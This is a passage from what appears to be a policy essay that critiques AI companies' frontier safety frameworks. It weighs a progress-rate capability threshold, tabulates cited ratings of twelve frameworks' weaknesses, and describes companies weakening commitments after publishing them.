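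This floor would be easy to audit, but it would miss a lot. A company that progressed at three times the baseline for two years would gain (3 − 1) × 24 = 48 extra months of progress without reaching the floor. It also measures only past progress. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's published scores rose at about 10 points a year, or roughly 0.6 times the baseline, yet two months later the company announced that it had met its own research threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept that the measure lags and present it as a minimum that every company should be willing to adopt. It may be useful as a minimum, but it couldn't replace Anthropic's stricter threshold.

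### Weaknesses that breadth would leave untouched

Many of the problems with safety frameworks are unrelated to how companies measure capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The ratings cover written commitments rather than what companies do, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was rated.

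| Weakness | Rating | Would a breadth scale help? |
|---|---|---|
| No search for unknown risks | Nine of twelve companies score 0%, the rest at most 10% | Somewhat, by prompting wider tests |
| Few numerical capability thresholds | Eight of twelve score 10% or less | Yes, if the number tracks danger |
| No clear statement of how much risk is acceptable | All score below 25% | No |
| Weak measures against loss of control | Median of 6% | No |
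| No internal audit of AI risks | Seven of twelve score 0% | No |
| No promise to let outside testers report without interference | All score 0% | No |

Half of each company's total score depends on how it reduces risks and who oversees its decisions, and a breadth scale would change neither. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A breadth score could lead a company to apply its safeguards sooner, but it wouldn't measure whether they were good enough.

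Companies can also weaken a threshold after publishing it. Google once gave a doubling of the earlier rate as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating", but dropped the figure in version 3.0 of its framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and a company could remove a breadth threshold just as easily.
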